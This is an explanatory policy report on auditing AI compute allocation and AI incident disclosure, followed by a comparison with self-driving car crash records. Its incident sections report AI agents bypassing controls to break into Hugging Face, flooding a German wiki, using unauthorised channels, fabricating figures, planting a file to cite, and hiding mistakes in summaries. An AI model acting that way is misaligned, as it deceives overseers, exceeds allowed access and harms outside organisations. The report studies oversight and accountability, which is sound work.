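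Publication under this scheme is a much stronger check than a fortnightly table of percentages, because it removes the reason to relabel research. The drawback is that a company wouldn't want to run its best production code in experiments it has to publish, so the safety research might use models unlike the ones the company sells. The August post therefore recommends starting with about 5% of compute, low enough that it would do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raising the minimum to perhaps 25% if the results are good. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more.

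Even honest safety work can help capabilities. The group modelled a scheme that gives 70% of compute to customers, 25% to published safety work and 5% to capabilities research. It assumed that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capabilities research. Under that assumption, a company could follow the rules and still have an effective capabilities research share of 10%, twice the official one.

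Some other limits don't require an auditor to separate safety research from capabilities research. If at least 70% of a company's compute had to go to outside customers, the auditor would have to tell customers from staff instead. Outsiders could also compare the reported share with the revenue in the company's accounts, since customers pay. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would start with a hard cap on a company's total research compute. That should be easier to check than a cap on capabilities research, but safety researchers would have to compete with other researchers for the permitted hours.

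### Work that the log doesn't show

Lifland divides the auditor's job into checking that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed allocation and checking that no other compute is in use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make much the same division for treaties between states. They further divide the search for undeclared use into looking for unexplained activity at known data centres and looking for undeclared data centres.

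A company could get round the log without building a secret data centre. It could run experiments on a partner's chips, use another company's models to do its research, or sell access to a contractor that generates training problems and sells the best ones back. The log would record the contractor's jobs as customer traffic, and if the contractor had a no-storage agreement, there would be a token count but no transcript. The August post suggests that companies should agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data. An auditor could check the company's invoices for breaches of such a promise, even when the log shows none.

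Companies could also exploit the time before a cap starts. The August post warns that companies facing a pause might produce training data in advance. If a cap were announced in November and started in January, they would have about six weeks to do this, and the log would show every hour of it as permitted research.

Outside estimates of a company's chips are too rough to reveal hidden compute on this scale. Cloud providers, which rent out chips, are better placed to find it. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, studied customers who split or alter their jobs to escape regulation, and concluded that providers could probably detect this. But a provider would need a reason to report a large customer, and some leading developers own their data centres.

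How much of this is feasible today depends on what is being verified. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the properties that inspectors could verify now or soon. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. Three of the six approaches they describe rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them, and they say that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attack. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes could start soon, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, also concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy.

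Most of this work is about rival states, which can do far more than a company to deceive an inspector. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors embedded in a company and backed by the government should be enough for rules within one country. That seems plausible for hidden chips, since a large cluster involves contracts, electricity bills and many employees who know about it. But devices can't solve the classification problem. A power meter or network monitor may eventually show that a cluster was training a model, but not whether the model was for a safety experiment. In the working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya doubts that checking only totals, such as the split between training and answering questions, would be enough for an agreement between countries that distrust each other.

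The auditor would also need lasting access to the company. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August post objected that the only demonstrated case of employee-level access was METR's at Anthropic, which was voluntary. A company could cooperate while the findings did it little harm, then restrict access once an audit threatened to delay training. Another reader replied that bank examiners have a legal right to enter. AI auditing is also a young profession. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out eight design principles for auditing the leading developers and calls them a long-term vision, whereas Dean and Larsen's cap would have started about six weeks after they proposed it.

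### What the published part is for

Lifland would like companies to publish their allocations, but he concedes that publication "isn't as necessary" as verification and that his argument strictly requires only VCA, not VCAD. He is surely right, at least for a research cap, that the auditor does most of the checking.

The published figure also lets competitors see that a company is slowing down, which might make them more willing to do the same. Dean and Larsen hope this leads to a "race to the top". They also expect publication to change behaviour inside the company. A chief executive who has to sign a public statement every two weeks, in a channel where false statements are penalised, will want to be sure that her staff haven't misled her. She would probably set up internal checks that no outsider had asked for.

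Direct replies to VCAD from the companies are hard to find. The closest thing in practice is Anthropic's plan to let embedded evaluators monitor its compute figures. OpenAI's proposal to pace by perplexity, which came five days after Dean and Larsen's, would measure the results of the research but not how many chips it used.

Some objections to pacing in general would also apply to a research cap. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in operation, and that it is much easier to support the idea than to defend any of the "many flawed mechanisms" for doing it. VCAD does propose a specific mechanism that he could criticize. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would have companies move resources away from the riskiest research only after automated AI research had passed a danger threshold, and they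 aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs. They do want more transparency immediately, so their position is compatible with starting the disclosures now and leaving the cap for later.

Competition law is a more practical obstacle. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an American court could see an agreement between rival laboratories to slow down as a conspiracy to restrict output, and existing exemptions offer only partial protection. A company that capped its own research and published the results, without any agreement with its rivals, would presumably run less risk. A shared 15% cap would probably need government involvement.

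Disclosure would also help rivals notice when a cap ends. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises another of the AI Futures Project's plans, under which the United States and China would pause progress in AI software while building up huge amounts of compute. If the deal collapsed, that compute would make the resulting race much faster. A research cap has a milder version of the same problem, because a company could take many of the chips it had moved to customers and return them to research within days. Fortnightly disclosure would be useful even with an error of 6 percentage points, because a rival that saw the research share jump from 15% to 60% would know within weeks that the restraint was over. If the reports stopped, the rival would have good reason to suspect the same.

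## Can incident records show that a developer broke its duties?

Incident records can occasionally show that a developer broke its duties, but an incident is rarely a breach in itself. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 makes it an offence for a model to misbehave. The duties mostly concern what the developer does afterwards, such as reporting serious incidents on time and truthfully, and whether it followed its published safety framework. To show a breach, an outsider has to know when the developer learned of the incident, what it told officials and what it had promised, but often has only a count of incidents.

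### Three incidents or thirty

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each publish how many times their AI agents did something unauthorised during one quarter. Alder reports 3 incidents and Birch reports 30.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 10 million | 40 million |
| Unauthorised acts per million sessions | 20 | 2 |
| Unauthorised acts | 200 | 80 |
| Share that the company's monitors catch | 10% | 75% |
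| Acts caught | 20 | 60 |
| Share of those that fit the company's definition of an incident | 15% | 50% |
| Published incidents | 3 | 30 |

Alder's agents misbehave ten times as often per session as Birch's, yet Alder publishes a tenth as many incidents. Its monitors miss most of the misbehaviour, and its definition of an incident, which might cover only acts that affected another organisation, excludes most of what the monitors catch.

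An incident count means little unless the reader knows how many chances there were for something to go wrong, which is known as the denominator problem. Dividing by the number of sessions gives Alder 0.3 incidents per million sessions and Birch 0.75, so Alder still looks safer. To judge whether it is, the reader also needs to know how each developer defines an incident and what share of incidents its monitors catch.

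A company can estimate what share of incidents its monitors catch by planting fake ones and seeing how many they find. Another method, which ecologists use to count fish, needs two monitors that work independently. Suppose one finds 40 incidents, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second monitor caught half of what the first one found, so it probably caught about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 60. The two lists together contain 50 different incidents, so both monitors missed about 10. If both tend to miss the same behaviour, the estimate will be too low, which is a real concern when one company has trained both.

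The definition of an incident depends partly on the record's purpose. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, starting with the policy goal. They count events that could have caused harm as incidents, along with events that did. That suits a system meant for learning, since people can learn from near misses too. But if officials or investors use the same count to judge a company, that company has a reason to define incidents as narrowly as it can.

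### Who published first?

Outsiders have done better with dates than with counts, because other people often hold records of the same event.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | First public account | Company's public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 21 July, with a fuller one on 26 August |
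| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with messages | Spring 2026 | Weeks before September | 4 September, by outside researchers | 5 September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July at the latest | 30 July, by Anthropic | 30 July |

Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI noticed anything wrong. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, stopped the cybersecurity tests its models were taking, and connected the tests to the intrusion a day later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet.

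Together, the two companies' dates show that OpenAI noticed the intrusion six days after it ended and three days after the victim announced it. This is good evidence against any claim that OpenAI was watching its tests closely, but not evidence that it reported late. If SB 53 applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery, until early August, to tell the state, and it had gone public by 21 July.

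California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, but the only date in the statute's required fields, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, is the date of the incident. Unless the Office of Emergency Services adds a field for the discovery date, even the official who reads the report can't tell from it whether it arrived on time.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a dormant site for German software developers where nobody was in a position to complain. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history, which OpenAI did not control. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so the agents' posts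 could not be mistaken for ordinary traffic. They would have been much harder to pick out on a busy site.

OpenAI confirmed its role the next day. Reuters reported that company officials had known about it and chosen not to disclose it, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's explanation was that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

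Both parts of that explanation lower the count. The first is a narrow definition, like Alder's. The second means that a company reports a type of behaviour once and doesn't report repeats, which are what readers most need to judge whether the problem is getting worse.

How much OpenAI's silence mattered depends on when it found out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, points out that the events closely resembled those that led to the July intrusion. An early report might have alerted others, including Hugging Face, if OpenAI knew before July, but it would have been too late if OpenAI found out in August. "Weeks" before September suggests August but doesn't rule out an earlier date.

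The researchers got an admission and a promise of new rules, but they didn't show that OpenAI broke a duty, because it isn't clear that it had to report the wiki to anyone. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly. Even if the code did require a report, it would go to the authorities rather than the public. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI wrote on X that it was working with dozens of regulators worldwide, but that doesn't show when any of them first heard about the wiki.

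California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the July intrusion, and 15 states have asked for evidence to be preserved, according to The Next Web. Those officials can demand the internal logs that would show who knew what and when.

Anthropic published its own incidents first. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, so some of the events were probably more than three months old when they became public. Such delays are common. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had all disclosed such incidents months late.

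Critics accepted Anthropic's facts but disputed the cause. The company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and weren't evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, according to a list of complaints by its critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dates can't settle that kind of dispute. A badly configured test explains how a model could reach a real organisation's systems, but somebody has to read the transcripts to find out what the model was trying to do there and whether it realised the target was real. An outsider with only the company's summary can notice that the explanation changed and ask why.

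### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, twelve days after the researchers' report, OpenAI released its new rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six incidents that it hadn't previously published. The rules cover cases in which a model acts against its intended goals, its instructions or its safety limits. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, the company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

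Under OpenAI's framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour, any employee can flag a case. Investigators then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, but has set no timetable for complex ones.

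Varghese notes in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the track without a deadline. That track is particularly for cases that involve third parties, so OpenAI has promised no date for the incidents that outsiders have most reason to ask about. There is a fair argument for taking longer, since a rushed account may be wrong and the victim may need time to repair its systems. But Hugging Face managed to say something within three days, and OpenAI could publish a short notice with the dates first and the analysis later.

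The six incidents show how far the targets are from past practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the dates when OpenAI discovered them, so readers can calculate the delay for four of the six.

| Discovered | What the model did | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures it couldn't find | 114 |
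| 25 May | Put a file on the internet so that it could cite the file as a source | 114 |
| 9 July | Wrote instructions into its summaries to hide mistakes, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 |
| 9 August | Put unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work | 38 |

In one of the remaining two, models used a software repository as a message board. In the other, a group of agents shared files through a public website, although their task allowed only local files.

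Even the shortest delay between discovery and publication was more than five weeks. Counting from discovery also leaves out the time before OpenAI noticed an incident. The Indian Express reports that in October 2025 a model uploaded a file so that it could cite it. This seems to be the incident in the second row of the table, in which case OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and almost four more to publish it. The company described the six incidents as behaviour it had observed in the last six months, which is accurate if they are counted by discovery date. To compare quarters, a reader has to know whether the company dates incidents by when they happened or when it discovered them.

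ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". The warning is right, since 27 altered summaries might be 27 out of a hundred or out of ten million. OpenAI also told reporters that the six incidents weren't a full list of known or ongoing cases and didn't represent the full range of severity. So a reader can't infer from the reports how many incidents there were or how bad the worst one was.

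Each report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the problem and what it will do about it. Outsiders have nothing to compare this account with for the incidents that stayed inside OpenAI's training systems. The file uploads are easier to check, because the website's owner could compare the report with its own logs if the report named the site and the day.

The framework is voluntary, as Scripps News notes, so missing a target would embarrass OpenAI but probably wouldn't break any law. Outsiders can still measure how long OpenAI takes, provided every report gives a discovery date. OpenAI could most easily avoid the targets by moving an awkward case to the slow track. Outsiders could see this happening if OpenAI stated the track in each report and published the number of cases waiting on each track. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers,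 outside researchers and regulators.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, compared the promises in OpenAI's safety framework with what the company had published about a new model. This is the clearest attempt so far to show a breach of SB 53 from public documents, and it didn't use an incident record.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), released with the model on 5 February, stated that this was the first launch the company had treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published plan for managing catastrophic risks, requires extra safeguards for such models. Fortune (2026) describes these safeguards as protection against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place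 before release, and argued that the company had therefore broken SB 53, which holds large developers to their own frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, Fortune reports. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the document released with the model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California's new AI law* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it had complied, and describes the case as a possible first test of the statute.

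If OpenAI's reading is correct, the next question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A critic could argue that it did by citing the system card, where OpenAI advertises the model's ability to take on long-running tasks that involve research, tools and complex execution. OpenAI may well mean something more demanding by the term, such as working for days without supervision. If so, the public needs to see the definition and the test result.

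The Midas Project's complaint also relied on the published documents not describing the safeguards, but a company can have safeguards that it doesn't describe. OpenAI more or less removed this doubt when it replied that the safeguards weren't required, which would have been a strange defence if they had been in place. Publishing the accusation therefore brought out a fact that wasn't in the documents.

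No public ruling seems to have followed by early December. The dispute resembles the one over xAI's turbines, where the two sides argued about the word "temporary". But here the company wrote the rule itself and clarified it in the same document that announced the first model it applied to. If regulators accept such clarifications, developers will have good reason to write vague frameworks. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a regulator could reasonably treat safety frameworks the same way.

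### Did the threshold exempt the July intrusion?

McCandlish's remark that the 10^26 threshold left out the Hugging Face incident has wider implications than the Midas complaint, because it suggests that California's reporting rules did not cover the most serious AI incident of the year. IT之家 gives the remark only in a Chinese paraphrase, and he may have meant only that a rule of this kind can miss such an incident. The statute clearly supports that weaker claim, since it makes reports about models below the threshold optional.

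The stronger version is difficult to confirm. Several models took part in the intrusion, and the threshold wouldn't have exempted OpenAI if any of them had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The company has said that the main one was an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", but without a training-compute figure for Sol, we can't tell whether that model exceeded the threshold. McCandlish was also guessing, unless OpenAI or an official told him the figure.

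Even with a lower threshold, the event would have to be a "critical safety incident". SB 53's definition consists mostly of events that cause death or injury, or harm from a catastrophe, and nothing like that happened at Hugging Face. The closest fit is a category for frontier models that deceive their own developer to get round its controls. It applies only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and says they communicated through unauthorised channels, so a lawyer could argue that the category applies. Another could reply that getting past a technical barrier isn't the same as deceiving the developer. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would probably bring the models within the law, but the intrusion might still not qualify.

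California could also end up receiving fewer reports. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers comply with a federal law or guidance document instead, if its reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. The federal standards don't have to require reports to California. OpenAI is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express. If the office accepted federal standards for such reports, a developer could choose to follow them and stop filing with the state.

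### Databases built from the news

Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents that don't depend on companies' filings. The best known is the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a published report of harm or near harm. Editors group reports of the same event under a single incident number. The database held more than 1,300 incidents in 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that collects news stories largely automatically.

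OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the event as an incident because a press article "explicitly states" that the model deleted people's files without consent, so the classification is only as reliable as that article. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. A prior warning makes it harder to allege that a company breached its duties by misleading users about the danger.

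*OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, describes a reorganisation. The entry was included because losing a safety team could plausibly make future incidents more likely. That is a defensible reason, but it means that a count of the monitor's entries mixes reorganisations with incidents such as deleted databases. The OECD also warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official view.

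Lists like these can include only incidents that are already public. The wiki incident happened in the spring and couldn't have appeared in any of them until the researchers published in September. The file that a model uploaded in October 2025 would have been missing for eleven months. Even when an incident is listed, the entry rarely contains the agent's reasoning or the commands it ran, because companies keep those private. The number of entries also rises when journalists take more interest, as they did after July, so readers can't tell from it whether incidents are becoming more frequent.

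An entry in a news-based incident list usually lacks the date on which the company learned of the incident, so it would be hard to use as proof that the company's report was late or false. The people it mentions may be more useful. A customer who lost a database to GPT-5.6 has backups, timestamps and probably emails with OpenAI's support staff, and a regulator who finds her through the list can ask for them.

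Readers can also check official totals against a list of publicly known incidents, starting with California's first annual summary in January. If the summary counts no critical safety incidents for 2026, either the Hugging Face intrusion didn't meet the legal definition or the office didn't review a report of it. If the total is one or more, readers will learn less, because the summary is anonymous and any incident it counts could be another developer's.

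## What have published records of self-driving cars revealed?

California's first summary of AI incident reports isn't due until January 2027, but the state has published reports on self-driving cars for about a decade, and the federal government has done so since 2021. The reports name the companies, and most entries describe a single event. Journalists, insurers and financial analysts have had years to look for companies whose safety claims don't match their filings.

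### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to log all disengagements and report them once a year, along with the miles driven. A disengagement occurred when the car's technology failed or when the test driver had to take over for safety. For each one, the company gave the date, the type of road, the reason, and whether the driver or the car had ended the automated driving.

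Companies had to judge when safety "required" a takeover. Google, whose project later became Waymo, decided by replaying takeovers in a simulator. Its first report listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles and left out routine takeovers. Apple reported about 69,500 disengagements in roughly 80,000 miles for 2018, or nearly one a mile. Midway through that year, it started counting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. By that definition, it had 28 in some 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles.

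Even with a shared definition, the figures wouldn't have ranked companies by safety. A company that tests in quiet suburbs will have fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown. A company can also improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes testing more dangerous. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, did well on this measure, but its co-founder Kyle Vogt publicly dismissed the measure in 2020 as a way to judge safety.

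The reports also left out a growing share of the driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles doesn't require disengagement reports for cars operating under a deployment permit, so a company's trips no longer appeared in the reports once it moved from testing to full public service.

The department proposed replacing the reports with other measures, and it finalised new rules on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies now have to report system failures, hard braking, stuck vehicles, more types of collision, and miles travelled. The proposal also included the notices police officers issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which should be especially useful because the company doesn't write them. Companies also have less room to reinterpret hard braking than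 a disengagement, because a sensor can measure it.

### The federal crash file

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has collected crash reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order that requires companies to file them. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

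NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current thresholds.

| What happened | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
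| Damage of $1,000 or less, if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Monthly report | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, if another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash, and an unverified allegation in a news story counts as notice, so a company can't gain time by investigating first. Penalties for late, incomplete or false reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

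NHTSA decided in advance that almost nothing on the form is a trade secret. A company may request confidentiality for only three items: the version of the driving software, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. It must justify the request and mark the specific words in the narrative that it wants to withhold. The public file contains the rest, including injuries, airbags and what the car was doing before the crash.

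The amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 reduced the number of reports. Previously, companies had one day to report the worst crashes, and they had to report any damage at all from automated driving. They also had to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, objected to these exclusions and said that the amendment did little about companies that underreport. The change also makes trends hard to interpret, because a company's count could have dropped in the summer of 2025 even if its cars drove no better.

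Disengagement reports included mileage but defined disengagement vaguely. The federal file defines its events fairly well, but without mileage it can't be used on its own to calculate how often they occur per mile. Counts of AI incidents also lack a denominator.

### Crash rates for Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car who could intervene. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that the federal file listed 14 crashes by January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries. The electric-car news site Electrek estimated from mileage in Tesla's financial results that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* relays Electrek's calculation of one crash per 57,000 miles, about four times the human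 rate.

The ratio depends heavily on which human drivers' crashes are counted. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) gives two other benchmarks.

| Human benchmark | Miles per human crash | Tesla's crash rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to police | 500,000 | 8.8 times |
| Minor crashes, from Tesla's own safety report | 229,000 | 4.0 times |
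| Police-reported crashes, adjusted for those that drivers don't report | 200,000 | 3.5 times |

None of these benchmarks counts crashes as the federal file does. Few human drivers call the police after touching a pole at 2 mph, but a robotaxi company has to report it. The same method makes Waymo look dangerous too. Dagens gives it one crash per 98,000 miles, 2.3 times the human rate by Tesla's benchmark, although careful studies find that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do.

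The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, searched the federal reports from 2021 to 2024 for crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts their share at 22% of 736 crashes. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would count, or one per 260,000 miles. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers in Waymo's four cities had a police-reportable crash about every 250,000 miles, almost the same rate. This comparison is rough, because the 22% comes from other companies' cars under the earlier, broader order, and Tesla's monitors presumably prevented some crashes. Still, counting only police-reportable crashes can change the result from "nine times worse than people" to "about the same" using the same records.

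By November 2026 the file had 43 reports on Tesla's robotaxis, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*, which also relays Electrek. The median speed was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph. The total had risen by 29 since January, a period in which Tesla says its cars drove 3.1 million miles with no employee aboard. If all 29 crashes happened on those miles, the rate was about one per 107,000 miles, roughly half the earlier one. Some probably involved cars with monitors, which would make the driverless rate even lower. But the mileage runs to 18 October and probably includes several weeks that the crash reports don't cover, which would make the rate look too low, especially for a fast-growing fleet. Motorhead (2026), a sceptical analyst's newsletter, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that robotaxi crashes in the latest data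 grew faster than miles.

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim Tesla made on its July results call. The federal order has no category for "notable" incidents. In October, Tesla published a fuller safety report with a stated method, which is summarised in *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (Tesla Mag, 2026), from a French site for Tesla enthusiasts. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. It estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 crashes with pedestrians or cyclists over the same 3.1 million miles.

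If crashes happen independently, a driver expected to have *m* crashes has a probability of e^(−*m*) of having none. At human crash rates, the chance of having none is about 0.01% for crashes with injuries, 1.7% for those that deploy an airbag and 59% for those involving pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla's record of no pedestrian or cyclist crashes is therefore almost useless as evidence, but its record of no injuries would be impressive if its injury count is fair.

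That count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla excluded one in which a third vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone in the third vehicle went to hospital. That seems reasonable if the count is meant to measure fault. But the federal file also has a September 2026 entry from Dallas, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. A robotaxi carrying two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider later alleged that they had sought medical care. Tesla may have left this incident out because it doesn't treat hitting a pothole as a collision, doesn't accept the allegation, or had an employee in the car. Because the entry is public, readers can ask Tesla why it was left out.

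### What was behind the redactions?

For months, the public couldn't learn from federal crash records how Tesla's robotaxi crashes had happened, because Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold the narratives as confidential business information. Electrek found that no other robotaxi company did so consistently, according to Dagens. Tesla also first reported only property damage from a July 2025 crash, then amended the report five months later to say that someone had gone to hospital.

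In 2026 some of the narratives became public. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, they showed that remote operators had been driving in two of the crashes. In one, the employee in the car asked for help, and the operator took over, accelerated, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. In the other, the operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

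Without the narrative, each of these crashes would look like a mistake by the software rather than by a person. The narratives therefore make Tesla's software look better, but they weaken the company's claim that its cars drive themselves. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* puts the total at five by September 2026. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. Waymo told a US senator that its remote staff advise the car and that the car can reject their advice.

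Crashes of Tesla's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, are also split between categories. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts four in the file for automated driving and four in the file for driver assistance, where a human was supervising. UA.News describes the four automated-driving crashes as minor and reports speeds of up to 5 mph in the two where the Cybercab hit something. The four driver-assistance crashes include a collision at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway and one that sent somebody to hospital. Tesla withheld the narratives of all four driver-assistance crashes.

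How a crash is categorized matters because companies don't have to report minor crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Under the federal order, a prototype of a system meant to drive itself counts as an automated driving system, even with a safety operator aboard. Tesla can presumably respond that these Cybercabs were using the supervised software it sells to the public. Outsiders can see that the category is open to question, but only NHTSA can demand the vehicle records needed to settle it.

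*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) found 236 crashes of Teslas using driver-assistance systems in the published records for July 2026, including four fatal ones that the public hadn't connected to the software. The records show that the system was on shortly before each crash, but not that it caused the crash. Motorhead counts 950 such crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier, and argues that miles rose more slowly. Tesla claims a large safety advantage for its supervised software. It concedes that the comparison requires assumptions, including how many crashes by human drivers go unreported, but maintains that the advantage is large enough to hold despite them.

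### Waymo's downloadable data

Waymo voluntarily publishes the number of miles its cars drive without a human driver, which had reached 271.3 million by June 2026. It also publishes a list of its crashes, with the federal report number of each and the outcomes Waymo assigned to it. A sceptic can look up each crash in NHTSA's file, check whether Waymo classified it correctly, and add back crashes that Waymo excluded, such as those in which nothing touched its car.

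Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities, excluding motorways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

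Waymo raised the human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police. Readers who distrust that adjustment can remove it, which lowers the benchmark to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to 74%. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it depends on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58.

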